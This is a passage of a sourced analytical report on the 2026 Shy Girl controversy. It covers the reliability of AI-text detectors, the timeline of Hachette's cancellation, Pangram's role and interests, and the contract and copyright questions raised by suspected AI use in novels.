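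The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of AI novels. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Share of novels that are mostly AI | Flags that are right, at a 0.5% false-positive rate | Flags that are right, at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 16% |
| 5% | 91% | 50% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% |

Nobody knows what share of self-published novels is largely AI-written. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI. This figure can't settle the question because it relies on the same detector, but a false-positive rate of 5% could account for only about a quarter of those flags. The real share may well be above 5%.

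Spero scanned *Shy Girl* because readers already suspected it contained AI text. Such text is presumably more common among suspected books than among novels in general, which makes the flag more credible. However, people are most likely to suspect books full of similes and melodramatic adjectives, and a detector may also wrongly flag more human-written books of that kind, which would make the flag less credible. I know of no measurement of either effect for horror fiction.

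### Why agreement between detectors counts for less than it seems

McIlroy found Pangram's report credible partly because Originality and GPTZero agreed with it. If three detectors each had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag about one in eight million human-written novels. If they always made the same mistakes, the rate would be one in 200, the same as for a single detector.

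Agreement between detectors rules out a fault peculiar to one company's software, but a human author whose style resembles a chatbot's could still mislead all of them. According to Russell and colleagues, existing detectors rely mainly on the same stylistic signals, such as word choice and sentence structure. Their makers also train them on text from many of the same chatbots.

The readers' judgments are not fully independent of the detectors either, because they objected to the book's word choice and sentence patterns, the same kinds of features that detectors use. Some also read it after watching the video or hearing about Pangram's result. McIlroy recommends using at least three services and remembering that all of them could be wrong. He would treat their reports as a reason to talk to an author, "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

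### Why the text cannot show who used AI

Even if 78% of *Shy Girl* were certainly AI text, Pangram could give the same result whether Ballard had generated it from an outline, used a chatbot to rephrase her own draft, or let an editor use one to rephrase it. According to Jabarian and Imas, detecting the stage of writing at which someone used AI is a future development, and even that would not show who used it.

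The 78% score fits some versions of Ballard's explanation better than others. One Goodreads reviewer, who linked to an image of Ballard's deleted YouTube comment, paraphrased it as saying that a friend may have run "certain parts" of the book through an AI tool. If the score is accurate, that would be too little AI use to explain it. But this is one reader's paraphrase, and other accounts of the comment describe much more extensive changes.

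An analysis of the plot might reveal a little more. Russell and colleagues built a detector that ignores style and uses only narrative choices, such as whether the story moves back and forth in time or how openly it explains its themes. It distinguished human stories from AI ones with a score of 93%. An editor who only polished sentences wouldn't change those choices, so if the plot of *Shy Girl* looked AI-generated, an edit of the prose would be unlikely to explain it, though plenty of human thrillers also have tidy plots. A human-looking plot would fit Ballard's account, but it would fit equally well if she had written the story and used AI for the prose herself. The method was developed on short stories, so its accuracy on a novel is unknown.

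Friedman relies instead on Ballard's own admission, saying that she "confessed to the role of AI herself". People often believe an admission more readily than the excuse that comes with it, because they assume nobody would invent damaging facts about themselves. That reasoning is weaker here because Ballard's excuse depends on the admission.

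## How did the accusation reach Hachette, and when was Ballard asked?

The New York Times contacted Hachette about AI in *Shy Girl* on 18 March 2026, the earliest documented contact with the company on the subject. The newspaper had been working on the story for almost six weeks, after a tip that began with a sales employee at Pangram. Ballard says the Times first contacted her on 19 March, the day Hachette cancelled the book. Neither she nor Hachette has said publicly whether the company asked for her side before it decided.

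### What readers had already said in public

The earliest dated accusation predates both acquisition announcements. Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, quotes a Reddit user who, in May 2025, had recently started the book and was confused by its formatting. The reader first thought the disordered formatting reflected the heroine's state of mind, then suggested that "maybe it's entirely AI written".

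| Public accusation | Hachette's next step |
|---|---|
| May 2025: the Reddit post about formatting | June 2025: news of the British acquisition |
| 24 July 2025: a Goodreads reviewer is "pretty sure" that AI generated the book | 30 July 2025: Orbit announces the American edition |
| January 2026: the frankie's shelf video, Spero's scan and further Reddit and Goodreads posts | 19 March 2026: Hachette drops both editions |

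These dates don't prove that Hachette ignored a warning when it bought the book. Publishers usually agree a deal some time before they announce it, and nobody has published the date of Ballard's contract, so Wildfire may have committed to the book before May. But it had about five months to notice the complaints between the first news of the deal and the British publication.

McIlroy puts the first accusations five or six months before Hachette announced that it was publishing the book, and SHuSH repeats the claim. Five or six months before the American announcement would be February 2025, when *Shy Girl* first came out, but neither source cites a post from then. The May post appeared about six months before the British edition went on sale, so McIlroy may have been counting back from that release.

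He also thinks it "strains credulity" that nobody at Hachette knew, because people who buy a book for its online chatter must have been following that chatter. This argument is persuasive about the company as a whole but weaker about any particular editor. In mid-2025 the accusations were a handful of posts among thousands of ratings, and someone who saw one could easily have dismissed it. By late January 2026 they were much harder to miss. The Times article, in the extract reposted by the blog Really Duck Soup (2026), describes a "chorus of allegations" building at that time while Hachette "stayed silent".

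Someone had also copy-edited the text for Wildfire, and Hachette Book Group promised American readers "never-before-seen chapters". A copy editor would almost certainly have noticed the repetition in the prose (Dorn counts more than 180 uses of "sharp"), but might well have taken it for the author's habit. An anonymous publishing employee, who was not talking about Hachette in particular, told Dorn that layoffs in the industry had mostly affected managing editors and copy editors.

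### Ballard's answer in January

Ballard publicly answered the accusation about two months before Hachette acted. Her comment under the video was deleted, but The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* reproduces its text, which is more specific than the paraphrases in other coverage.

In it, Ballard says that she had no money for a professional editor and that someone in her writing group offered to help. She says this person reworded the book and encouraged her to write more poetically, "and I listened". She denies using AI herself but says she "only later realized" that the helper may have put parts of the book through an AI tool. She accepts that she should have made a final careful pass. She doesn't say that she had no time for one, although the newsletter countercraft reported this.

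The text also complicates her account. An offer of help from a writing group doesn't sound like the "hired" acquaintance in the March reports, although a small payment would reconcile the two. And if she followed advice to be more poetic, she did some of the rewriting herself.

Anyone at Hachette who read the comment would have seen Ballard's denial, but also learned that she thought AI might have altered the version the company bought. She also said that the traditionally published edition did not have the "formatting and editing issues", though it isn't clear that this assurance covered any AI wording. Hachette has not said whether anyone there saw the comment. The Times may also have missed it, since its article said that Ballard did not appear to have addressed the allegations "on her feeds".

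### How the story reached The New York Times

McIlroy has published the only detailed account of what happened next. At the beginning of February 2026, he was discussing publishing with a salesperson Pangram had recently hired. *Shy Girl* came up, and the salesperson sent him a link to an old Reddit thread.

McIlroy first checked with Jane Friedman that nobody had written the story. She had only half noticed the allegations, but thought they were worth an article. He then contacted John Maher, the news editor of The New York Times Book Review, who had once edited him at Publishers Weekly. Maher said McIlroy could not write the piece because he works as a consultant to the industry, and gave it to Alexandra Alter, a reporter who covers publishing. Alter emailed McIlroy on 6 February.

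Over the next five weeks he answered Alter's questions by email and telephone, and told her what he had found out about Ballard, the two editions and the detector results. He repeatedly pressed her to publish, because he feared that the story would not appear until after the American release in April or that the newspaper would lose interest. Hachette was approached forty days after Alter's first email.

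In the reposted extract of the resulting article, Spero "heard of the claims" about the novel and decided to test it, and McIlroy appears only as a consultant with views on AI policy. Both descriptions are accurate, and Spero had posted his own scan in January. But the extract does not mention that a Pangram employee had pointed McIlroy to the book, or that McIlroy had brought it to the newspaper.

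McIlroy's own complaint is about credit. He says Maher had promised to make his role clear, and later acknowledged his frustration and offered to support an opinion piece, which the paper's opinion editor turned down.

### What Pangram and McIlroy stood to gain

Pangram sells AI detection, so a scandal over undetected AI text in a major publisher's novel is good advertising for it. According to a magazine article reposted in *Growing AI Scandal With Careers At Stake* (Kirhat, 2026), Spero urged publishers on LinkedIn after the cancellation to moderate AI-generated content strictly and "draft and enforce robust AI-use policy". The article describes a pattern in which a crowd suspects a text, Pangram confirms the suspicion, and the company then "sells the solution". Its writer nevertheless concludes that the detector works much better than most people think.

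Pangram did well in the following months. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of Spero, lists partnerships with the newsletter platform Substack, the media-rating company NewsGuard and PubShield, a service that scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism. In July 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for Pangram. The profile does not attribute any of this to *Shy Girl*.

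The Drey Dossier goes further and calls the sequence a "pipeline". Spero's post of 23 January had attracted only 2,125 views and 17 likes. About a week later, a salesperson for the detector mentioned the book to a consultant with press contacts, and by March Pangram's result was in The New York Times. The newsletter infers that the story reached the newspaper because the post had failed.

The steps are well documented, mostly by McIlroy himself, but the intention behind them is not. The newsletter says it is not claiming that anyone "sat in a room and planned this". McIlroy remembers the book coming up in a general conversation, and he chose the Times himself. The accusation was also spreading without Pangram's help, through the frankie's shelf video. Still, a salesperson doesn't need a plan to mention a story that makes the product look good. The Substack partnership also grew out of an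 informal contact. A journalist urged one of Substack's founders to work with Pangram the day after she attended a dinner the company hosted. Messages inside Pangram about placing the *Shy Girl* story would support the claim that this was planned, but nobody has produced any.

Neither Spero nor Pangram appears to have replied publicly to the pipeline charge. In the CJR profile, Spero responds to more general criticism. He says people distrust Pangram because so many earlier detectors were bad, and he rejects claims that it harvests writers' data. He says the company's purpose is to make the internet more honest.

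McIlroy's interests are less direct. According to The Drey Dossier, his consultancy works with publishers and technology companies that sell to them. He discloses that he has known Spero for a couple of years and trusts his technical approach. Neither he nor the newsletter reports any payment from Pangram. He openly wanted recognition, and he complains that the affair brought him "near-zero value".

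The newsletter also points out that McIlroy had once faced such an accusation himself. In July 2024 the book distributor Ingram withdrew his book about AI in publishing after an automated filter flagged it as AI-generated. After he posted about this on LinkedIn, an Ingram executive offered to look into it, and the book was back on sale within days. He said AI had touched about 1% of the text and wondered in Publishers Weekly how many other authors might be in the same position.

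He reportedly told the newsletter The Drey Dossier that his friend had said the ebook he had Pangram scan was a purchased copy, and that he had been trying to avoid piracy.

### Why nobody contacted Ballard sooner

McIlroy says he would have liked to interview Ballard, but he had no agent or public contact details for her and could see no way to reach her except through Hachette. He was unwilling to ask the company because he would have had to either alert it to the story or mislead it about why he wanted to contact her.

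Reporters often delay approaching the subject of a story so that nobody can spoil it, but they normally do so before publication, with enough time for a proper answer. Once Alter had taken over the reporting, the Times was responsible for approaching Ballard. McIlroy asks in his essay why Alter did not insist on access to Ballard before the article ran. He supposes that she did request contact details and that there may not have been time. The Drey Dossier objects to McIlroy raising this question when he had decided against contacting Ballard himself.

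Only The Drey Dossier reports Ballard's statement that the Times first contacted her on 19 March, and the Times does not seem to have confirmed or disputed it. An earlier message may have failed to reach her. Her statement fits the rest of the record, though, because her email reached the newspaper late that Thursday night. McIlroy also noticed that the original article did not say the Times had tried and failed to reach her. If so, the newspaper probably published first and added her denial when it arrived.

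### Was Hachette approached on 18 or 19 March?

The Times approached Hachette on Wednesday 18 March. Its report, as SHuSH quotes it, says the company pulled the book "on Thursday, a day after" the approach. That Thursday was 19 March. The Washington Times also reports a one-day gap.

The Drey Dossier puts the approach on 19 March, the same day as the cancellation, without giving a source. The newspaper is a better authority on when it made its own enquiry. The newsletter may have confused the approach to Hachette with the approach to Ballard. It also misdates the Ingram episode, placing it eight months before the *Shy Girl* story when the gap was about twenty.

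*Publishing Cancelled a Novel Over AI*, a post on the blog of the writing app Writeo, makes a different mistake. It says the Times published its investigation first and Hachette cancelled the novel within 24 hours. But the newspaper's first report already included the cancellation, so Hachette must have decided before the article came out.

### A "thorough and lengthy" review in one day?

SHuSH concludes that the review Hachette described to the Times took place within 24 hours after the company learned about the story, and calls Hachette "hugely incurious" about the earlier accusations. Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside* also gives the company little credit for catching the problem, since it had been happy to sell the novel in Britain and was about to sell it in America.

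Few people would call a one-day review lengthy, but it might be thorough. One day is long enough to read a 352-page novel and scan it with several detectors, and Pangram returned its analysis to McIlroy overnight.

The two accounts are compatible if Hachette had started its review before the Times called. The video and Ballard's reply to it would have been an obvious reason to start one in January, and a company can investigate privately while saying nothing in public. There are a few signs that this happened, all of them weak:

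- The Slop News, a site that describes its newsroom as AI-powered, attributes to Hachette a statement to The Wall Street Journal about a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". If the Journal printed those words, they are the company's clearest claim to have begun earlier. A machine-written summary is poor evidence that it did.
- Particle.news' *Hachette Cancels U.S. Release of 'Shy Girl' and Pulls U.K. Sales*, another automated summary, says that readers had emailed Hachette and helped to bring the review about. The same page also says that evidence from the Times prompted it.
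- The American release date seems to have moved from April to May shortly before the cancellation. A publisher with doubts about a book might well postpone it, but publishers also postpone books for many ordinary reasons.

Somers reported the company's "prior to article" remark, but it doesn't establish the timing, since it would also fit an overnight decision. McIlroy has wondered whether the Times held the story back to give Hachette time to prepare its response. He offers no evidence for this, and it would contradict the newspaper's account that it approached Hachette only one day before the cancellation.

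Hachette has released no dated document that would settle the matter, such as an internal email from February commissioning a detector report. It did not immediately answer The Daily Dot's request for comment, and Orbit did not respond to Dorn, who also got no answers from more than 30 book editors asked how they were handling AI submissions. Wall notes that Hachette has made no definitive statement about the allegations themselves. Its chief executive, David Shelley, told a trade conference in New York on 4 June that the company did not want "any kind of culture of suspicion or disbelief in authors", according to Writeo, but the quoted remark does not explain the timing of the review.

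If Hachette began its review earlier, it was not simply reacting to a newspaper. But Wildfire would then have kept selling the British edition while another part of the group investigated the text, and the company would have had weeks, rather than hours, to speak to Ballard.

### Did Hachette hear Ballard before deciding?

Nobody has published evidence either way. Hachette could have reached Ballard, since it had dealt with her directly from the start. Even on the shortest timetable, it could have phoned or emailed her on 18 March.

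McIlroy writes that Hachette cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself in the court of public opinion", a remark that Publishers Weekly repeated. This concerns her public defence and doesn't establish that Hachette failed to ask her privately. The literary agent Jennifer Weltz, also in Publishers Weekly, blamed the affair on a lack of "communication and transparency", but the article doesn't suggest that she knew what Ballard and Hachette had said to each other. Hachette says it requires authors to attest to their originality, but this is a general rule and doesn't show whether anyone questioned Ballard again in 2026.

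The parts of Ballard's email that newspapers quoted or summarised include no complaint that Hachette refused to listen. The Drey Dossier has spoken to her several times and argues that every institution involved failed her, but it reports only when the Times contacted her, not whether Hachette did. A statement from Ballard that Hachette never asked her would have been the strongest support for that argument. She may have kept quiet because of the legal action she mentioned in March, or the newsletter may not have asked.

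## What allows a publisher to cancel a book over suspected AI use?

A publisher can usually stop publishing a book without proving that anyone used AI. To end the contract for breach or recover money from the author, it needs evidence that the author broke the contract. Ballard's contract for *Shy Girl* is not public, and Hachette has not said which terms it relied on, but model contracts and publishers' policies give a good idea of the usual terms.

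### What does an author promise by calling a work "original"?

Almost all publishers' standard contracts contain an originality warranty, in which the author promises that the work is their own original creation. In the *Model Trade Book Contract*, a template from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, the author promises that the work "is original and has not previously been Published in any form", apart from some listed exceptions. Ballard had already self-published her novel, so she could not truthfully have made the second half of that promise, and her contract presumably had its own wording.

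"Original" is ambiguous if the contract doesn't mention AI. In copyright law, the word mainly means that the author did not copy the text from somebody else. Chatbots rarely reproduce long passages of existing books, so their prose might count as original in that sense. In ordinary speech, an author's original work is one the author wrote, which excludes AI prose. But a strict version of this meaning would also exclude ghostwritten memoirs and heavy editing by humans, which publishers accept all the time.

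The Authors Guild says in *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers* that including AI text without disclosing it "may put a writer in breach" of the warranty. In 2026 the Guild published a new clause, and its announcement explained that the clause was partly meant to make clear that "original to the author" means the author, not AI, wrote the text. This suggests that the Guild did not want to rely on the word "original" alone, although lawyers sometimes spell out things that are already clear.

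Penguin Random House also requires "original" work. It told Publishers Weekly that it has trained its editorial staff to "set parameters around A.I. use" with authors and illustrators. An editor and an author could agree, for example, that the author may brainstorm with a chatbot but not paste in its paragraphs. An agreement made in conversation is more flexible than a contract clause, but much harder to prove if the two later disagree about what they decided.

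In the same clause of the Guild's template, the author also promises that they are "the sole owner of the copyright in the Work", which may help a publisher more. If nobody owns the American copyright in an AI-written passage, the author doesn't own it either, though they could reply that they own all the copyright that exists in the book.

An author may break the promise of originality without knowing it. The Guild suggests adding "to the best of Author's knowledge" to the promises about libel, privacy and infringement, but its template doesn't include those words in the promise of originality. In *Author Warranties Options for Contract Clauses*, the Independent Book Publishers Association argues that authors should make these promises because only they can know whether the promises are true. This argument is weaker when an editor has changed the text without telling the author how.

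### Rules on using and disclosing AI

A publisher can avoid most of the argument about the word "original" by asking the author for an AI disclosure, a statement of whether and how AI was used in making the book. Disclosure clauses existed well before Hachette acquired *Shy Girl*. Duane Morris' *The AI Update* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Guild announced one on 1 June 2023.

Publishers' early AI clauses mostly covered what publishers could do, rather than authors' use of AI. Hershberger (2024), in *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts*, reported that Penguin Random House, Hachette Book Group and Macmillan had wording available that barred them from licensing a book for AI training without the author's permission. Friedman notes in *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract* that Penguin Random House's contract also had the author agree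 to the publisher's use of AI tools in its normal business.

British advice to authors had a similar emphasis. The Mary Sue's *Authors Band Together to Address AI Concerns in Publishing Contracts* reported that the Society of Authors, a trade union for writers, issued its first official guidance on AI in June 2023. The society advised authors to make sure their contracts were clear about how publishers would use their work, according to The Bookseller's *SoA urges vigilance in new AI guidance for authors*. This protects writers from a publisher's use of AI but doesn't tell them how they may use chatbots themselves.

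Hachette's American company had gone further by the time of the *Shy Girl* deal. Hachette Book Group's *AI Technology And HBG* (2025), guidance for its authors last updated on 20 March 2025, calls it "vital" that submitted work is "original to them, and not generated by AI technology". Authors must give their editor a summary of any use of AI tools in creating the text by the time they submit it. Hachette said this requirement "will be a part of our new contractual language on AI".

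It is uncertain whether any of this bound Ballard. Her contract was probably with Hachette's British company, which may have used different terms. The future tense also means that a contract signed in the spring or summer of 2025 could have been on the old form. Guidance on a website does not normally become part of a contract unless the contract refers to it.

The guidance is less clear about editing than about writing. Hachette does not require authors to disclose AI use for "editing, correcting or otherwise refining text". Its examples are spelling, grammar and vocabulary tools such as those in Microsoft Word, "or similar tools". An editor who asked ChatGPT to make every paragraph more poetic would be doing something quite different, but an author might still consider that refining text.

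The British publisher Bloomsbury has a more explicit policy. Its *AI Policy for Authors and Illustrators* (2025) allows authors to use AI to help with editing only on a private system, and forbids them to put any of their work into a publicly accessible one. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* instead limit the amount of AI text, and the author and publisher can negotiate that limit.

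| Policy or clause | AI-written text | AI editing | What the author must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette Book Group | Not acceptable | Spelling and grammar tools are fine | Any AI use in creating the text, apart from listed uses |
| Bloomsbury | Not acceptable | Only with a private AI system | Any AI use beyond research and brainstorming |
| Authors Guild clause | A trivial amount, or up to 5% | No separate rule for authors | Any AI-generated text in the manuscript |

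For an 80,000-word novel, the 5% limit is 4,000 words, or roughly one chapter. The share of AI text would be difficult to measure because the author and publisher could disagree about whether to count a sentence that a chatbot reworded without changing its meaning. Pangram's result of 78.4% for *Shy Girl* is so far above the limit that a modest error would not matter, but a score of 8% for another book could cause a dispute.

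Some policies also state a penalty, such as Edinburgh University Press' *AI policy*, which lets the press reject a manuscript if its author has not followed the rules. An outright ban in the contract gives a publisher clearer grounds to act. In November 2026, the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after finding generative AI in the art. According to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), the author's and artist's contracts had both banned it, so nobody needed to debate the meaning of "original". A publisher with such a ban still has to establish that someone used AI.

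### Why do publishers care about copyright?

The Authors Guild's *Writers Legal Guide* (2022) calls the author's grant of rights under copyright "the heart of the transaction". Those rights let a publisher stop other people from selling the same text. An author can only grant the rights they have, so the publisher gets less than it paid for if the book contains AI passages that copyright doesn't protect.

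American copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register an image with his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its director, Shira Perlmutter. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place. Thaler had named no human author, so the court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made partly with AI.

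The Copyright Office decides such questions case by case. Friedman, in *AI and Publishing*, summarises its position and the current law:

- Nobody has copyright in text that a chatbot generated and no person changed.
- Writing prompts, even long and complicated ones, does not make someone the author of the result.
- People do have copyright in their own sentences, in their creative changes to AI text, and in the way they select and arrange it.
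- If someone uses AI to edit a human draft, the draft keeps its copyright, but the wording that the AI adds has none.

In 2024, for example, the Office granted limited protection to a novel that the army veteran Elisa Shupe had written with extensive help from ChatGPT. The protection covered only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the AI text, so other people may reuse individual AI sentences from the book but need permission to copy all of it.

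Someone who sold pirated copies of a complete novel like Shupe's would still infringe her copyright, so SmarterArticles goes too far for such a book when it argues that an exclusive right with unknown holes in it "may not be worth anything". But a publisher would struggle to stop someone who copied only the AI-generated passages, and it might not know which passages those were.

Undisclosed AI use also complicates copyright registration. The owner of an American work must normally register it before suing for infringement, and the Copyright Office tells applicants to identify and exclude AI text if there is more than a trivial amount. A publisher can't do this accurately if the author hasn't disclosed that text. Hachette cites the Office's position on registration as its reason for requesting a summary of AI use. Chicago Reference's *AI Guidelines* also link disclosure to copyright.

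In Britain, by contrast, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives copyright even to works that a computer generated without a human author. The legal author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. Protection lasts 50 years from the year of creation, instead of the author's lifetime plus 70 years. Lawyers disagree about whether purely AI-written prose can meet the separate requirement that a literary work be original, so such prose may not be protected.

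The British rule could also give someone other than the author part of the copyright. If an editor used a chatbot to rewrite a novel, the editor might be the person who made the "arrangements", and would then own the copyright in the new wording unless they had signed it over. An author who had promised the publisher that they were the sole owner could have broken that promise without knowing it.

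American copyright probably isn't the whole explanation, because Hachette dropped both editions. It fits Orbit's decision better than Wildfire's, although Wildfire also had a stake in the American rights, which it had sold to Orbit. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' AI use tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle". A book that many readers refuse to buy is a bad investment even if its copyright is sound.

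### Dropping a book without proving AI use

A publisher can most easily drop a book before it accepts the manuscript. Most contracts let the publisher decide "in its sole discretion" whether a manuscript is acceptable. The Authors Guild objects that this is "an easy way out of a contract". Its own contract template requires the publisher to send written comments and give the author 60 days to revise, and allows rejection only for editorial quality.

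Friedman suggests that a publisher with suspicions may be safer rejecting a manuscript for poor quality than making an accusation it can't prove. This spares the author a public accusation, but it also makes the real reason very hard to challenge. An author accused of using AI can produce drafts and messages, but these don't rebut an editor's claim that the prose is repetitive.

It was probably too late to do this for the British edition of *Shy Girl*, because Wildfire had already accepted and published the book. But Orbit had bought the American rights from Wildfire, so it had probably promised Wildfire, rather than Ballard, that it would publish the book. If so, the two companies, which are in the same group, could have agreed to cancel the American edition, and Ballard's rights would depend on her contract with Wildfire.

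A publisher that has accepted a book can also decide not to publish it and bear the cost, without either side having to prove how the book was written. Under the Authors Guild's template, the publisher has 12 or 18 months from acceptance to publish the book. If it doesn't, the author can demand publication, wait six months and then end the contract. The author keeps the advance (money paid before the book earns any royalties) and can claim any part still unpaid.

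Once a book is on sale, the publisher can generally stop printing and selling it, as publishers routinely do with books that no longer sell. Taking a book off the market is therefore different from ending the contract, though readers may not see the difference.

Some contracts also have a morality clause, which lets a publisher withdraw from the contract if the author's conduct damages the book's prospects. Most of the Big Five now use these clauses, according to the Authors Guild. The Guild opposes them and wants any such clause to cover only "proven or admitted conduct". In its suggested version, the publisher must explain its reasons in writing and give the author 30 days to deny the conduct in a sworn statement. Ballard has admitted only that she should have checked an edit more carefully, which is hardly immoral. But under a loosely worded clause, public anger might be enough for a publisher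 to withdraw, even if the accusation were false.

A publisher's discretion has some limits. The Guild notes that American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so a publisher should not invent a complaint about quality to escape a deal it regrets. English law has no such general duty, though courts sometimes find one in long-term business relationships. If Ballard's contract is with Hachette's British company, English law may well govern it.

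### Who keeps the advance and the rights?

A publisher that rejects a manuscript often wants its advance back. The Guild recommends that the author repay it only from the "first proceeds" of selling the book elsewhere. Some publishers demand all or half of the advance even if the author never finds another buyer. An author whose book has become too notorious to resell could therefore owe money that the Guild's terms would let them keep.

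Indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Under the Authors Guild's template, the author must cover the publisher's losses from a legal claim that results from a broken warranty. For example, if a chatbot had reproduced a page of another writer's novel in the book, and that writer sued the publisher, the author could have to pay. But the template would not make the author pay for wasted printing costs or bad publicity if nobody had brought a claim.

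Many publishers' contracts are harsher and extend indemnity to "alleged breaches", so an author could owe legal costs over an accusation that turned out to be wrong. Some publishers can also withhold an author's royalties while a claim is open. The Guild would prefer to delete that power. If it stays, the Guild wants the publisher to release the money, with interest, if nothing has come of the claim within 12 months.

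Reversion, the return of publishing rights to the author, does not happen automatically when a publisher withdraws a book, according to Writer Beware's *The Importance of Reversion Clauses in Book Contracts* (2012). The author must follow the steps in the contract, which usually begin with a written request. Until the rights revert, the publisher may hold exclusive rights to a book it has no intention of selling.

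Reversion also leaves existing sublicences in force, according to the Authors Guild. If Orbit's deal with Wildfire was a sublicence, Ballard could recover her rights from Wildfire but still have to wait for the sublicence to end before selling the book to another American publisher.

### Three cases under a typical warranty

Suppose a contract does not mention AI, but in it the author promises that the work is original and that they own all of its copyright. The promise has no exception for things the author didn't know.

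A publisher that claims the author broke this warranty has the burden of proof, but it only has to show that a breach is more likely than not. However, an author who sues first may have to prove that they kept their own side of the contract. New York, where many American publishers are based, requires this of anyone suing over a broken contract.

| What happened | Did the author break the warranty? | What must the publisher prove? |
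|---|---|---|
| The author generated the prose with AI | Probably | That a substantial part of the text is AI-written |
| A hired editor rewrote it with AI without the author's knowledge | Probably, if the rewriting was extensive | The same, but not who used the AI |
| The detector was wrong and nobody used AI | No | A breach that did not happen |

Without proving any of this, the publisher may in each case reject a manuscript it hasn't yet accepted, decline to publish an accepted one and pay the agreed amount for doing so, or stop selling a published one. It may also ask the author for drafts and an explanation.

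If the author generated the prose with AI, their best defence is that "original" only means "not copied". A publisher would reply that it was paying for the author's own writing. Hachette supports that reading in its guidance, where it tells authors that it "contracted with you based on your unique talents and experience". Proving that the author used AI is harder. Friedman writes that a publisher can't simply terminate a contract because a detector flagged the book. A chatbot prompt left in the manuscript by mistake would be much better evidence, and in a lawsuit the publisher could try to obtain the author's chat history. The court only has to find AI use more likely than not, so a detector result might still help prove it alongside other evidence.

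The most difficult case is one in which an editor used AI without the author's knowledge. Friedman says that authors must review and approve all edits, and that they are considered responsible for the final text once they do. On that view, the author has broken the warranty despite being deceived. The author could argue that a human editor's rewording would not have made the book unoriginal, and that the story and the underlying draft are still theirs. This argument is good if the editor polished a few chapters but poor if most of the sentences were replaced.

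An innocent explanation can also help the publisher. Under a warranty with no exception for ignorance, the publisher only has to prove that the manuscript contains AI text, and an author who blames an editor (as Ballard does) may be conceding that it does. A disclosure clause could have the same effect, because the Guild's version requires the author to disclose any AI text in the manuscript, which they can't do if they don't know about it. But the publisher would probably have lost less than in the first case, because the author's draft would still have full copyright.

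Holloway, in *‘Shy Girl’ Controversy Raises AI Editing Questions*, compares this to doping in athletics, where athletes usually receive some kind of ban even if their coach supplied the banned substance and they took it by accident. The comparison is useful, but anti-doping rules explicitly make athletes responsible for what is in their bodies, and they also provide for hearings and reduced bans when an athlete was not at fault. A contract that only contains the word "original" doesn't give an author that warning or a hearing.

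If the detector was wrong, a publisher that terminated the contract for breach has itself broken the contract. The author can defeat the publisher's claim without proving that they wrote every sentence, though dated drafts would help. But if the publisher never alleged a breach and used its discretion to drop the book, an innocent author may have no claim under the contract beyond the advance and the return of the rights. The author probably couldn't force the publisher to say whether it still believed the accusation.

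## What has the cancellation cost Ballard, and what can she do in law?

Ballard has lost both Hachette editions of *Shy Girl* and most of her public presence, and she says the controversy has badly harmed her name and her mental health. Her financial losses are not public. She said in March 2026 that she was pursuing legal action, but no news of a lawsuit had appeared by early December. She could try four kinds of claim, and her explanation that an editor used AI weakens all but the one against the editor.

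### The book and the money

The American edition was the larger loss, because it would have put the novel into shops across Ballard's home country for the first time. It is unclear what happened to the unsold British copies. In a Fortune commentary (2026), a memoirist asserted, without giving a source, that Hachette pulped them. The day after the announcement, litlaughluv wrote that the existing copies were still on sale. Both could be right if Hachette recalled the stock later.

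Ballard had also given up the self-published edition that made her known. It disappeared from Amazon at the height of its popularity, according to litlaughluv, and second-hand copies sold at inflated prices. The A.V. Club links its withdrawal to the Hachette deal. After the cancellation, Mind Matters' *Novels* found *Shy Girl* listed on Amazon as out of print, with limited availability. Ballard could publish it again herself if she has the rights back, but neither she nor Hachette has said whether she does.

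The size of her advance is not public either, and it is not known whether Hachette paid all of it or asked for any of it back. The advance probably matters more than the lost British royalties. At a typical rate of 7.5% to 10% of the cover price, the 1,800 print copies sold would have earned her about £2,000 to £2,700, and a publisher pays royalties only once they exceed the advance.

She may owe money as well. According to the anonymous forum post about the first cover, which Ballard may or may not have written, the painter Whyn Lewis asked for an account of all royalties from the book. Foster writes in *Tried by Algorithm*, an essay critical of Hachette and the online accusers, that Lewis took legal action over the painting. Foster could not establish how it ended.

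### Her name, her accounts and her other books

Publishers Weekly reported that Ballard had wiped her social media presence, and litlaughluv believes she left to protect her mental health. She had found her readers through social media, so leaving it was a professional as well as a personal loss. Goodreads also disabled reviews of *Shy Girl*.

The main evidence of harm to her health is her email to The New York Times, quoted by BANG Premier and many others. Nobody else has described her condition in any detail. But her statement is easy to believe, because litlaughluv reports that many of the comments about her were openly racist or sexist and that many had nothing to do with AI.

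The suspicion also spread to her other writing. Besides the claims about *Sugar* and *We All Rot Eventually*, which she rejects, readers argued that ChatGPT had written her answers in an interview with the website Bookstr. litlaughluv's writer thought one answer was clearly AI-generated, but accepted that the style did not confirm it. Blaming someone who edited the novel would not explain the interview answers, so this accusation damages Ballard's credibility in a way the others do not. But it rests on a few short passages, and most people are bad at judging whether AI wrote such passages.

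Ballard's first novel, *Sugar*, came out in late 2024 and had more than 3,000 Goodreads ratings when *Shy Girl* was cancelled. It is unknown whether readers have stopped buying it or the novella. No new book, publisher or agent had been announced by early December 2026.

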